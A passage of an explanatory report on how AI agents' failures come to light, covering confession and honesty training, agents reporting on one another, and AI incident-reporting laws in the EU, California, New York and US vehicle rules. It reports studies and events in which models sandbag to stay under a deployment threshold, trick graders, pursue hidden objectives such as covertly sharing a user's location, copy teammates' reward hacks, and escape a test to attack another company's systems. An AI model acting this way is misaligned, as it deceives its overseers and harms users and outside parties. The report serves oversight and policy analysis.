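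*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compares a model's confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had behaved badly, it was much more likely after training to admit that it had failed an objective. Before training, it had often said it was unsure. When it had behaved well, it usually said so or didn't raise the matter, both before and after training. This suggests that false confessions are fairly uncommon, at least in these tests.

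Results seemed to get worse on one test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model was told that a score above 50 per cent would prevent its deployment. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay under the limit. An operator who received such a confession would know what had happened but might misjudge how serious it was.

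Barak and colleagues argue that honesty earns more reward in a confession because it is the easiest option. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming problem correctly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader earns more reward on average. In the confession, however, a model that cheated can point to the line of code where it did so. Even if a lie would fool the confession's judge half the time, an honest admission earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time.

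An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. OpenAI used the same judge to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. During training, the model's answers tricked the judge more often, while its confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of its failures.

The argument is weaker for a model that denies any fault, or admits a trivial one and omits a serious one. The judge can check an admission by looking where the model points, but it may have to search the whole job to disprove a denial. A more capable model might also be better at predicting which omissions the judge would miss. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and reports only relatively small experiments, so it is unclear whether honesty would remain the easiest option at larger scale.

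Confessions also cover mainly what the request asks about. Barak and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about, and in many of their comparisons a monitor given confessions did worse than one given the reasoning. Some of those tests measured the influence of hints, which is a poor fit for confessions. Confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning. That could become valuable, because AISI found that models can do more and more without writing their reasoning down.

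### Teaching honesty with simple mistakes

A different method trains a model to admit ordinary factual errors. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) generated 385 school-level questions and two conversations for each, one in which the model answered correctly and one in which it answered falsely. In both, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, none of which involved agents or hidden goals.

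The researchers then gave the model long tasks of 20 to 150 turns, each with an open objective and a hidden one that it was instructed to keep secret. In one task, the model had to book travel for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even though other flights cost far less. In another, it had to plan a day trip and secretly share the user's location with an outside address. Afterwards the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

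Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1 per cent of control cases. Li and colleagues summarise these results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raised the score from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of its hidden objective, depending on the task, while ordinary GPT-4.1 revealed none.

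The F1 score would be far lower in ordinary use, where failures are much rarer than in the test, in which half of the transcripts involved a hidden objective. In the previous section's example of 1,000,000 runs with 100 failures, a false admission rate of 1 per cent would produce about 10,000 false admissions. The F1 score would then be about 0.02, even if the model admitted every real failure. The method is therefore more useful for investigating a run that is already under suspicion than for routinely questioning every agent.

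After training, the model completed the hidden objectives about as often as before and avoided a monitor about as well. It also admitted to objectives it had failed to achieve, so its admissions were better evidence of its instructions than of the damage it had done. As a side effect, the share of cases in which it followed its developer's standing instructions over a conflicting user request fell from 72 to 61 per cent. A model that is more willing to ignore standing instructions will also be more willing to ignore an order to keep a secret. Li and colleagues think this effect contributed to the main result but was probably not the main cause.

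They also warn that they supplied the hidden objectives in written instructions. A model that picked up a bad objective during training might respond differently, and might not be able to describe it. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives, partly because some objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful.

Both methods change the weights (the learned numerical values) of the model that does the main task, so they could affect how well it performs. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off during the main task, so the reporter can't alter the agent's normal behaviour.

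A company that has trained a model that reliably reports its own failures can't assume the next version will be equally reliable. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20 times with the same procedure on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34 and 49 per cent, but the share of failures that the model reported ranged from 26 to 90 per cent.

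Tiny differences could produce this spread. Feng and colleagues saved one model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the randomness in its later attempts. The ten versions admitted between 11 and 88 per cent of their failures, the widest spread in eight such tests. The researchers made reporting more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour after a failure, which also made the small model somewhat worse at solving puzzles.

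These results come from small models on artificial tasks, and OpenAI's method should keep confessions steadier because it rewards them directly. The results still mean that developers should measure candour again after every retraining, because it can drop sharply while the score on the main task stays the same.

The form of the question also affects how informative the answer is. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers gave models an abstract description of a situation, asked how they would behave, and compared the answers with what the models did. The correlation was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement. An operator therefore learns little by asking an agent whether it tends to cheat, and should instead ask what it did in a particular run.

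### When the model does not know

OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its own mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but it means the method is weakest on innocent mistakes, which may be the most common kind of failure in unattended work.

Asked to confess after the overnight merge, the agent would list the instruction to merge duplicate records and mark it as fully met. The answer would be honest, because the agent believed that the two customers were one person. For failures of this kind:

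P(self-report | failure) = P(recognises it) × P(reports it | recognises it)

If the agent recognises 30 per cent of its failures and reports 95 per cent of those, it reports 28.5 per cent of all its failures. Reporting every failure it recognises would raise this only to 30 per cent, while doubling the recognition rate would raise it to 57 per cent. To improve recognition, the operator could have the agent check whether the phone numbers and recent orders agree for each merge and report every conflict. This would make the agent look at evidence it may have skipped the first time.

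Li and colleagues tested how far honesty depends on what a model believes. They collected very difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained the model to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, its later willingness to reveal hidden objectives mostly disappeared. Much of that willingness returned when they instead trained it to answer according to its mistaken belief. This training apparently teaches a model to say what it believes, but it won't correct a mistaken belief.

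Feng and colleagues say their measurements can't establish whether a model that didn't report an error missed it or noticed it and said nothing. In one experiment, inserting a message that told the model its answer was wrong did not make its reporting more consistent. Supplying the first few words of an admission had a larger effect. In that setting, at least, the main problem was not that the model didn't know about its failure. On a different puzzle, the models rarely checked their answers until the researchers added examples of checking to the training.

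Operators therefore need to find out which problem they have before choosing a remedy. When someone independently finds a failure, operators can search the agent's reasoning and tool calls for signs that it had noticed the failure. The Epoch AI transcripts contained such signs, so better checking would have done little to improve those write-ups. Either problem could have led to the claim about recovery in the Replit case.

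### Another agent as the witness

A model normally gives a confession only when asked at the end of a task. Developers can also give an agent a tool for sending alerts while it works. An alert could stop a bad job after the third wrong merge instead of the three-hundredth, but the agent has to decide to send it. Agents that work in teams could also report on one another, which would help when the agent at fault hasn't noticed its error or chooses not to report it.

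Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested conditions close to these in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An agent could submit honest code and fail, or use a simple reporting channel by writing "ABORT" and explaining the problem.

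Seven per cent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone. In teams, where each agent could see its teammates' earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. The same reporting channel was open to them throughout. Claude Opus 5.5 used it to report the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Anthropic's other models may not do the same. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

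Vaid had another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna review the submissions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. The model evidently could recognise cheating in another agent's code, even though it often cheats under social pressure itself. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one went on to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing the rejected work would stop the cheating from spreading.

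The effect of a warning depended heavily on where the honest agent put it. When submissions carried no accepted or rejected label, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, a note above the honest agent's code in the shared record had almost no effect. After a chat warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated if the system had already accepted the earlier cheat, compared with 20 per cent if that cheat was unlabelled. Vaid also cites a case study in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it spreading. An agent that witnesses a failure therefore needs a way to report it to someone with the power to act.

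Adding agents to a team improves failure reporting less than one might expect. If each of three agents has a 70 per cent chance of reporting a failure, and they act independently, at least one will report it 97 per cent of the time. If they have picked up the same habits, so that they all report it or all stay silent, the figure remains 70 per cent. Vaid's results suggest that agents sharing a workspace can become alike in this way, which is a reason to use a reviewer outside the team that sends its findings elsewhere. However, all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and a reviewer may find a wrongly merged customer record much harder to spot.

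An outside witness also lacks access to the internal processing behind the original agent's answer. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can draw on all of this processing, including parts it never wrote down, but they had not measured how much this helps. Li and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from questioning their honesty-trained model about transcripts that ordinary GPT-4.1 had produced. The model detected hidden objectives in these transcripts only slightly less well than in its own, but it recovered fewer details and was more easily misled by an innocent cover story.

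### Who should receive the report

An eCall goes directly to a public service, but an agent's self-report normally stays with the company that runs the agent. People disagree about whether some reports should also go to outsiders, such as an affected customer or a regulator.

Self-reports may be inaccurate, which is a strong reason to keep them inside the company. Harmless runs so heavily outnumber failures that most self-reports, like a monitor's alerts, could be false alarms. Staff, unlike customers, can check each report against the logs before alarming anyone. The Replit agent wrongly claimed that the data was gone for good, and a similar error could do a lot of damage if it went straight to the people affected.

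Outside messages can also create new failures. A report about the overnight merge might include both customers' addresses and so repeat the breach it describes. Hidden instructions like those in the Copilot attack could make the agent "report" confidential data to an attacker. And an agent that decides for itself when to bypass its operator is taking a serious step based on judgment that may be mistaken.

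Outside reporting could also lead agents to admit fewer failures. OpenAI's method works because the model isn't penalized for confessing, but a company may lose a great deal if every confession reaches a regulator. Feng and colleagues' 20 models solved similar shares of their puzzles but differed enormously in how often they admitted failure. A company choosing among versions that varied in this way could pick the one that admitted failure least often and give up little performance, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

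A company that learns of a failure may not pass the information on. In the first section's invented example of 400 failures, staff recognised 144 and reported 101. They already knew about the other 43, so better internal reporting would not have recovered them. Some operators, particularly individuals who leave an agent running at home, will never read their systems' reports.

The people affected by a failure can often act sooner than the operator. A customer who learns that an agent has changed their address can correct it before the next parcel goes out. Organisations with no connection to the operator have an even stronger claim to be told. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents from another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. The agents reached no private data, but a website's owner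 needs to know about an attempted break-in even if the operator considers it unimportant.

Most of the objections apply to messages that an agent writes and addresses at its own discretion. They are weaker against a fixed notice that ordinary software sends when a log shows a specific event, such as a change to a customer's address or an attempt to enter another organisation's system. The notice could name the operator, the time and a contact, and leave out the agent's explanation. An eCall already works roughly like this: a measured event triggers it, its contents are set in advance, and it goes to a known recipient.

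For now, agents should probably send full self-reports to the operator and limited notices of this kind to affected outsiders. The evidence on self-reports is too mixed to justify letting agents contact regulators freely. Fixed notices would still miss failures that leave no clear trigger in the log, and an operator embarrassed by the notices could switch them off unless a law or contract required them.

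## Legal duties to monitor and to report

A law can require a company to keep records of what its AI systems do, to check those records for failures, or to report the failures it finds. None of these duties achieves much alone. If the company behind the overnight merge had to keep its logs for six months but nobody had to read them, it could delete the evidence before anyone saw it. If the company only had to report failures it knew about, it could comply without filing a report, because its staff believed the job had succeeded. Only a duty to check the records would bring the wrong merges to anyone's attention, and current laws are vaguest about that duty.

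### What the main laws require

Wei and Heim counted only four jurisdictions that had adopted incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. New York adopted one a month later.

The EU's AI Act contains all three duties, but mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and requires them to monitor how it operates. Six months would cover every complaint in the earlier example, where customers noticed misdirected parcels over a period of 120 days. But merging customer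 records is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these rules would probably not apply to that agent.

The Act's main monitoring duty is in Article 72. It requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform for as long as the systems are in use.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report within 15 days of the date when it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is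 ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. A first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) offers draft guidance and a template for these reports. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident and how Article 73 interacts with other EU reporting duties. The Commission accepted comments on the draft until 7 November 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025).

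Few of these duties have any practical effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 kept their original date of 2 August 2026, which still holds for everything the Omnibus did not postpone, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Articles 72 and 73 have little to apply to before December 2027.

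Even then, older systems will largely be exempt from the rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the requirements will apply to a stand-alone system already on the market only if its provider substantially modifies it after the new date. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could sell it for years without having to file a report, unless the tool is intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply.

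The Omnibus also loosened the duty to monitor. The Commission had been due to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, but it now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. The stated reason is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation, but the change also lets them decide how thorough that monitoring should be.

Separate rules already apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show compliance, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in news reports, social media and incident databases, and to help users and others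 report them, but these sources rarely include failures that no user witnessed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As enacted, it gives them 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

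SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they identify incidents. It imposes no general duty to search for incidents, so how hard a developer has to look depends largely on what it promised in its framework. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries, so a reported failure may never enter the public record under the company's name.

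New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The bill that legislators had passed that June counted from when the developer learned of the incident, or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had happened. Counting from a determination lets a company delay the deadline by investigating slowly, even when its employees already have facts that would have started the count under the June bill.

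The AI Act's duties to log, monitor and report do not cover driverless cars, which the EU leaves to its vehicle legislation. UN regulations fill part of the gap in the countries that apply them. Regulation 157, on Level 3 motorway systems, requires makers to monitor incidents in the field and report critical ones. Regulation 171 sets similar requirements for Level 2 systems. A clause quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, requires makers to notify the approval authority "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence they become aware of, if the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds.

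A wider UN regulation on automated driving systems has been proposed. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists post-deployment monitoring among the regulation's provisions. A final vote was expected later in 2026. Adoption would not bind manufacturers directly. Each signatory, including the United States, would begin its own process for bringing some or all of the text into national law, and could decline to do so if it explained why.

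| Rules | Who must report | Which events | What starts the clock | Deadline | Duty to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; infrastructure disruption; breaches of fundamental rights | Provider, or in some cases deployer, becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or widespread infringement | Yes, but the provider largely chooses the method |
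| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, including searches of public sources |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | Discovering the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Only what a large developer's own framework promises |
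| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Similar to California | Determining that an incident occurred, as announced | 72 hours | Similar to California |
| UN Regulation 171 | Makers of Level 2 systems | Safety-critical occurrences with the system on, or on within the previous 5 seconds | Becoming aware | As soon as practical | Yes, makers must monitor systems in use |

### Filings and enforcement in 2026

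The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested several of these laws. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report.

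The Act leaves room for that doubt because the models escaped from an internal test, and the Act generally exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. Another exemption covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The damage to a victim's systems is the same whether or not the model is on sale. Internal tests often run with nobody watching, so exempting them would leave out many unwitnessed failures.

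On 31 July, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission did not treat the reports it already had as a full count.

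Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories point out that the most demanding EU obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. They also want the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if the answers to its questions are inadequate.

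California's SB 53 did not cover the attack. The attack probably fell outside the law's definitions because it caused no known death or injury and began in a test. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers its narrower scope a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

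California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued the company in November. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), his central allegation is that a lack of safeguards led to the attack. This allegation concerns prevention more than reporting.

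The Midas Project, a watchdog, made the accusation most directly tied to SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can see when a promised document is missing, but they can't see when an incident report is missing, especially if the company itself doesn't know about the incident. In none of these cases is a company penalised for failing to look for incidents. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will influence AI governance well beyond the state, so a decision there on how closely companies must monitor could matter elsewhere.

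### Why a company may prefer not to know

For every deadline in the table, the duty to report starts only when the company learns of the event. A company can't report what it doesn't know about, but this rule also means that it can go months without noticing a serious failure and still not miss a deadline. If an agent breaks into another company's systems in May and its developer doesn't find out until September, a 15-day limit starts in September.

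A duty triggered by knowledge can also make it profitable for a company not to know. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) analysed companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Closer internal policing deters some crimes but also uncovers others, which the company then has to pay for. If this added liability exceeds what the company saves through deterrence, it will police its staff less. Tougher penalties can make this worse, because they increase the company's liability for each crime it helps to expose.

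The same reasoning applies to AI failures. Suppose a firm has 100 hidden failures. If it doesn't look for them, 5 per cent will surface through a journalist or an angry customer, and each of these will cost $1 million in fines, compensation and lost business. If it does look, it pays $1 million for monitoring and finds 80 failures, which cost $100,000 each to report and fix. Of the 20 it misses, 5 per cent still surface.

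Cost of not looking = 100 × 5% × $1m = $5m

Cost of looking = $1m + 80 × $0.1m + 20 × 5% × $1m = $10m

A firm that minimises its costs therefore looks for failures only if the expected penalty for not looking exceeds $5 million. The people harmed would want it to look. If each failure that stays hidden costs them another $200,000, finding 80 would save them $16 million, more than three times what looking adds to the firm's costs.

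Monitoring may make employees behave better because they fear being caught, but the main benefit of monitoring an agent is that staff can fix the failures they find. If each of the 80 failures would otherwise recur once a year, preventing the repeats saves the firm $4 million a year (80 × $50,000). After one year, these savings reduce the total cost of monitoring to $6 million, which is still more than the cost of not monitoring. After two years, the total falls to $2 million and monitoring becomes cheaper. Companies are therefore most tempted not to monitor when failures are isolated or when they are focused on the short term.

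Real companies have other reasons to look for failures, such as protecting their own systems and keeping customers. OpenAI says it monitors nearly all of its internal coding agents, although no law in the table clearly requires monitoring on that scale. The hypothetical example shows that a reporting duty based on knowledge gives companies no reason to look, and may discourage those whose other reasons are weak. It does not show that companies avoid finding failures in practice.

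### How the law could reward looking

Legislators could require monitoring, as Article 72 does, but a company can comply by using a poor monitor. Suppose the firm in the example buys one for $200,000 that finds only 20 of the 100 failures. Reporting those costs $2 million, and the 80 that remain hidden cost an expected $4 million. The total is $6.2 million, much less than the $10 million for good monitoring, so the firm will choose the weakest monitor the regulator accepts. A monitoring requirement therefore needs a minimum recall and a way to measure it.

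The penalty for not looking must also be large enough to deter the firm. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. If failing to look were a single violation, the firm would rather pay the fine, even if California were certain to catch it. Fines under the AI Act for breaches of Article 72 could reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a firm with a turnover of $1 billion, the maximum fine is $30 million, so a one-in-six chance of paying it would match the $5 million.

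Another remedy is to treat a company as knowing whatever a reasonable reviewer would have found in its data. The General Order on vehicle crashes partly does this by counting unverified information from any source as notice. In the example, suppose the firm pays an extra penalty for each failure that surfaces and that its logs would have revealed, unless it had searched properly and missed it. Five failures are expected to surface, so an extra penalty of just over $1 million each makes searching cheaper than not searching.

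A rule that treats a company as knowing whatever is in its logs gives it a reason to keep fewer of them. The rule therefore works only alongside a duty to keep records, such as the six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26. The European Union has also given the AI Office power to order a company to retain all data needed to assess compliance, for systems the office supervises. Such an order helps once an investigation is likely, but the logs of an unnoticed failure may be gone by then.

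Leniency reduces the cost to the firm of finding failures. The firm would prefer looking without any new penalty if the cost of each failure it finds fell from $100,000 to below $37,500. A regulator can waive its own fines but not the cost of repairs or compensation. If fines made up $60,000 of the $100,000, waiving them would reduce the total cost of looking to $5.2 million, just above the cost of not looking. A small expected penalty for not looking would then be enough to make looking cheaper, compared with the $5 million needed before.

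The best-known model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report hazards and their own mistakes. A person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, provided the violation was not criminal and did not involve an accident. The ten days start when the person knew, or should have known, of the violation.

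NASA runs the system, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation. Wei and Heim think this separation helped win reporters' trust, because NASA has no power to punish them and can keep their identities confidential. They also note that a regulator may be reluctant to invite reports that make its oversight look bad. They find that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because fear of fines discourages the candour that learning requires. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes.

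The aviation system fits unwitnessed failures only in part, because it depends on individuals who know what happened, and a company with unread logs may have no one who does. The FAA's separate voluntary disclosure programme for airlines and other regulated businesses is a closer match, because it offers leniency to companies that report and fix their own violations before the FAA finds them. But a company that could escape the consequences of any failure by filing a form would have less reason to prevent failures. Leniency should therefore cover only prompt reports of failures the regulator did not already know about, and should leave victims' claims intact.

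The EU offers companies weaker reassurance. According to act legal, a report made under the Commission's template for general-purpose models is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Act also lets authorities consider whether a company reported the infringement itself when they set a fine. Neither provision promises a lower fine, so a company's lawyers could still reasonably advise against searching for failures.

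Outside audits raise the chance that hidden failures are discovered whether or not the company looks for them. In the example, looking becomes cheaper than not looking once that chance exceeds 11.25 per cent. An auditor who could find 80 per cent of hidden failures would need to visit only about one firm in 12, chosen at random, to raise the chance to that level. Auditors may do worse in practice, because they rely on the company's records and may hesitate to embarrass a client who pays them. The AI Office can avoid this conflict of interest by appointing its own experts and inspecting company premises. SB 53 does not require outside audits, and large developers only have to describe how they use third-party assessors.

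Audits combined with a duty to keep records look the most promising of these remedies, because they do not depend on a company's willingness to find its own failures. Leniency for companies that report their own failures would make audits less adversarial, since a company that expects an audit would have a reason to report first.

### Burden, privacy and trivial reports

Companies object that the number of reports they file understates the work of complying, an argument the Alliance for Automotive Innovation makes against the General Order. NHTSA expects about 3,704 crash reports a year involving driver assistance, but carmakers must review every crash they hear about to decide whether it qualifies. From 2018 to 2022, they submitted an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year under an older reporting rule. That is nearly five for each expected report,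 though many concern vehicles without driver assistance. Early accounts are often ambiguous, so staff must also keep revisiting cases.

The burden is real, and it will grow as these systems spread. But a careful manufacturer would do much of the review anyway to find defects. The Alliance would support a single national database for automated vehicles if states and cities could not add their own reporting requirements, which seems a reasonable way to cut duplication. Its proposal to stop collecting Level 2 reports altogether would save more work, but regulators would depend on other sources, such as drivers' complaints and the older rule.

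Privacy is a harder problem for agents than for cars because a duty to monitor agents makes a company read material that customers and employees never expected anyone to see. Software can do most of the reading, and the European Union's AI Office may use the information it collects only to enforce the AI Act, but neither safeguard protects stored logs from theft. A company could reduce that risk by checking each run as soon as it finishes and keeping only the flagged extracts, but investigators could then never reconstruct a failure that the monitor missed. That may be the right choice for agents that handle sensitive conversations and can do little damage, but it would be a poor one for agents that can delete data or move money.

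Regulators also have reason to worry about receiving too many trivial reports. If every alert from the monitor in the earlier example counted as knowledge of an incident, the regulator would receive more than 60 false reports for each real one. Article 73 avoids this by requiring a report only when there is a reasonable likelihood that the AI system caused a serious incident. It also lets companies send an incomplete report first and correct it later. A time limit for reviewing alerts would stop companies from leaving them unread to avoid judging whether that likelihood exists.

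Limiting reports to serious incidents can hide minor failures that are widespread. A few hundred wrongly merged customer records would fall below every threshold in the table, even if thousands of companies made the same mistake. Legislators could require individual reports of serious failures and periodic totals for minor ones, along with the number of runs the company checked. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A similar summary for minor failures would add little paperwork and, unlike separate incident reports, would show regulators how often an agent fails.

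## How a crash gets into the US reporting system

NHTSA has collected crash reports under the General Order since 2021, so the order has a longer track record than the newer AI laws. Like those laws, it requires companies to report only incidents they learn about. What they learn depends heavily on whether the vehicle belongs to a robotaxi fleet or to a private owner.

### Which companies must report

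The General Order is a demand that NHTSA serves on named companies, not a regulation. Its legal basis is the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which lets NHTSA order anyone to file reports or answer specific questions. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), NHTSA served the first version on 108 companies on 29 June 2021. By May 2026 the list had 106 names, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

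NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, applies to a list of companies that includes carmakers such as Ford and Tesla, robotaxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox, and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. Private drivers and independent dealers do not have to report. A listed company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

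NHTSA already received crash claims and notices under the older rule mentioned in the previous section. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that these reports weren't enough because manufacturers file them only once a quarter and only when a third party has made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports also don't identify which vehicles had an ADS or a Level 2 system. Under the General Order, NHTSA wants just enough information, soon enough, to decide which crashes to investigate for a possible safety defect.

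### What makes a crash reportable

The crash must happen on a publicly accessible road in the United States. The ADS or Level 2 system must also have been on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on during that period counts too. At 60 mph a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so a crash can meet this condition even if it happens several hundred yards after the driver takes back control.

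A vehicle can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a lamp post, the robotaxi's operator must report the crash, provided the damage is large enough. Once a vehicle counts as involved, the duty to report depends on the outcome of the crash and the type of system.

| Outcome of the crash | ADS | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
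| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, but the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
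| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |

A vulnerable road user is anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with four or more wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The serious outcomes count no matter which person or vehicle in the crash they affect. If a Level 2 car pushes another car into a wall and only the other car's airbags deploy, the manufacturer of the Level 2 car still has to report the crash.

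NHTSA applies stricter criteria to an ADS because no human driver is involved. The empty robotaxi that clipped a parked car in the first section's example belongs in a monthly report even if the damage comes to only $50, because the robotaxi hit the other car. A crash like the real one in which a passing car hit a parked Waymo's mirror would need a report under the current rules only if the damage was likely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA designed this exception to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated one. It may filter out fewer than expected, since even a small bump to a car fitted with ADS sensors could easily cost more than $1,000, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation.

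### What changed in June 2025

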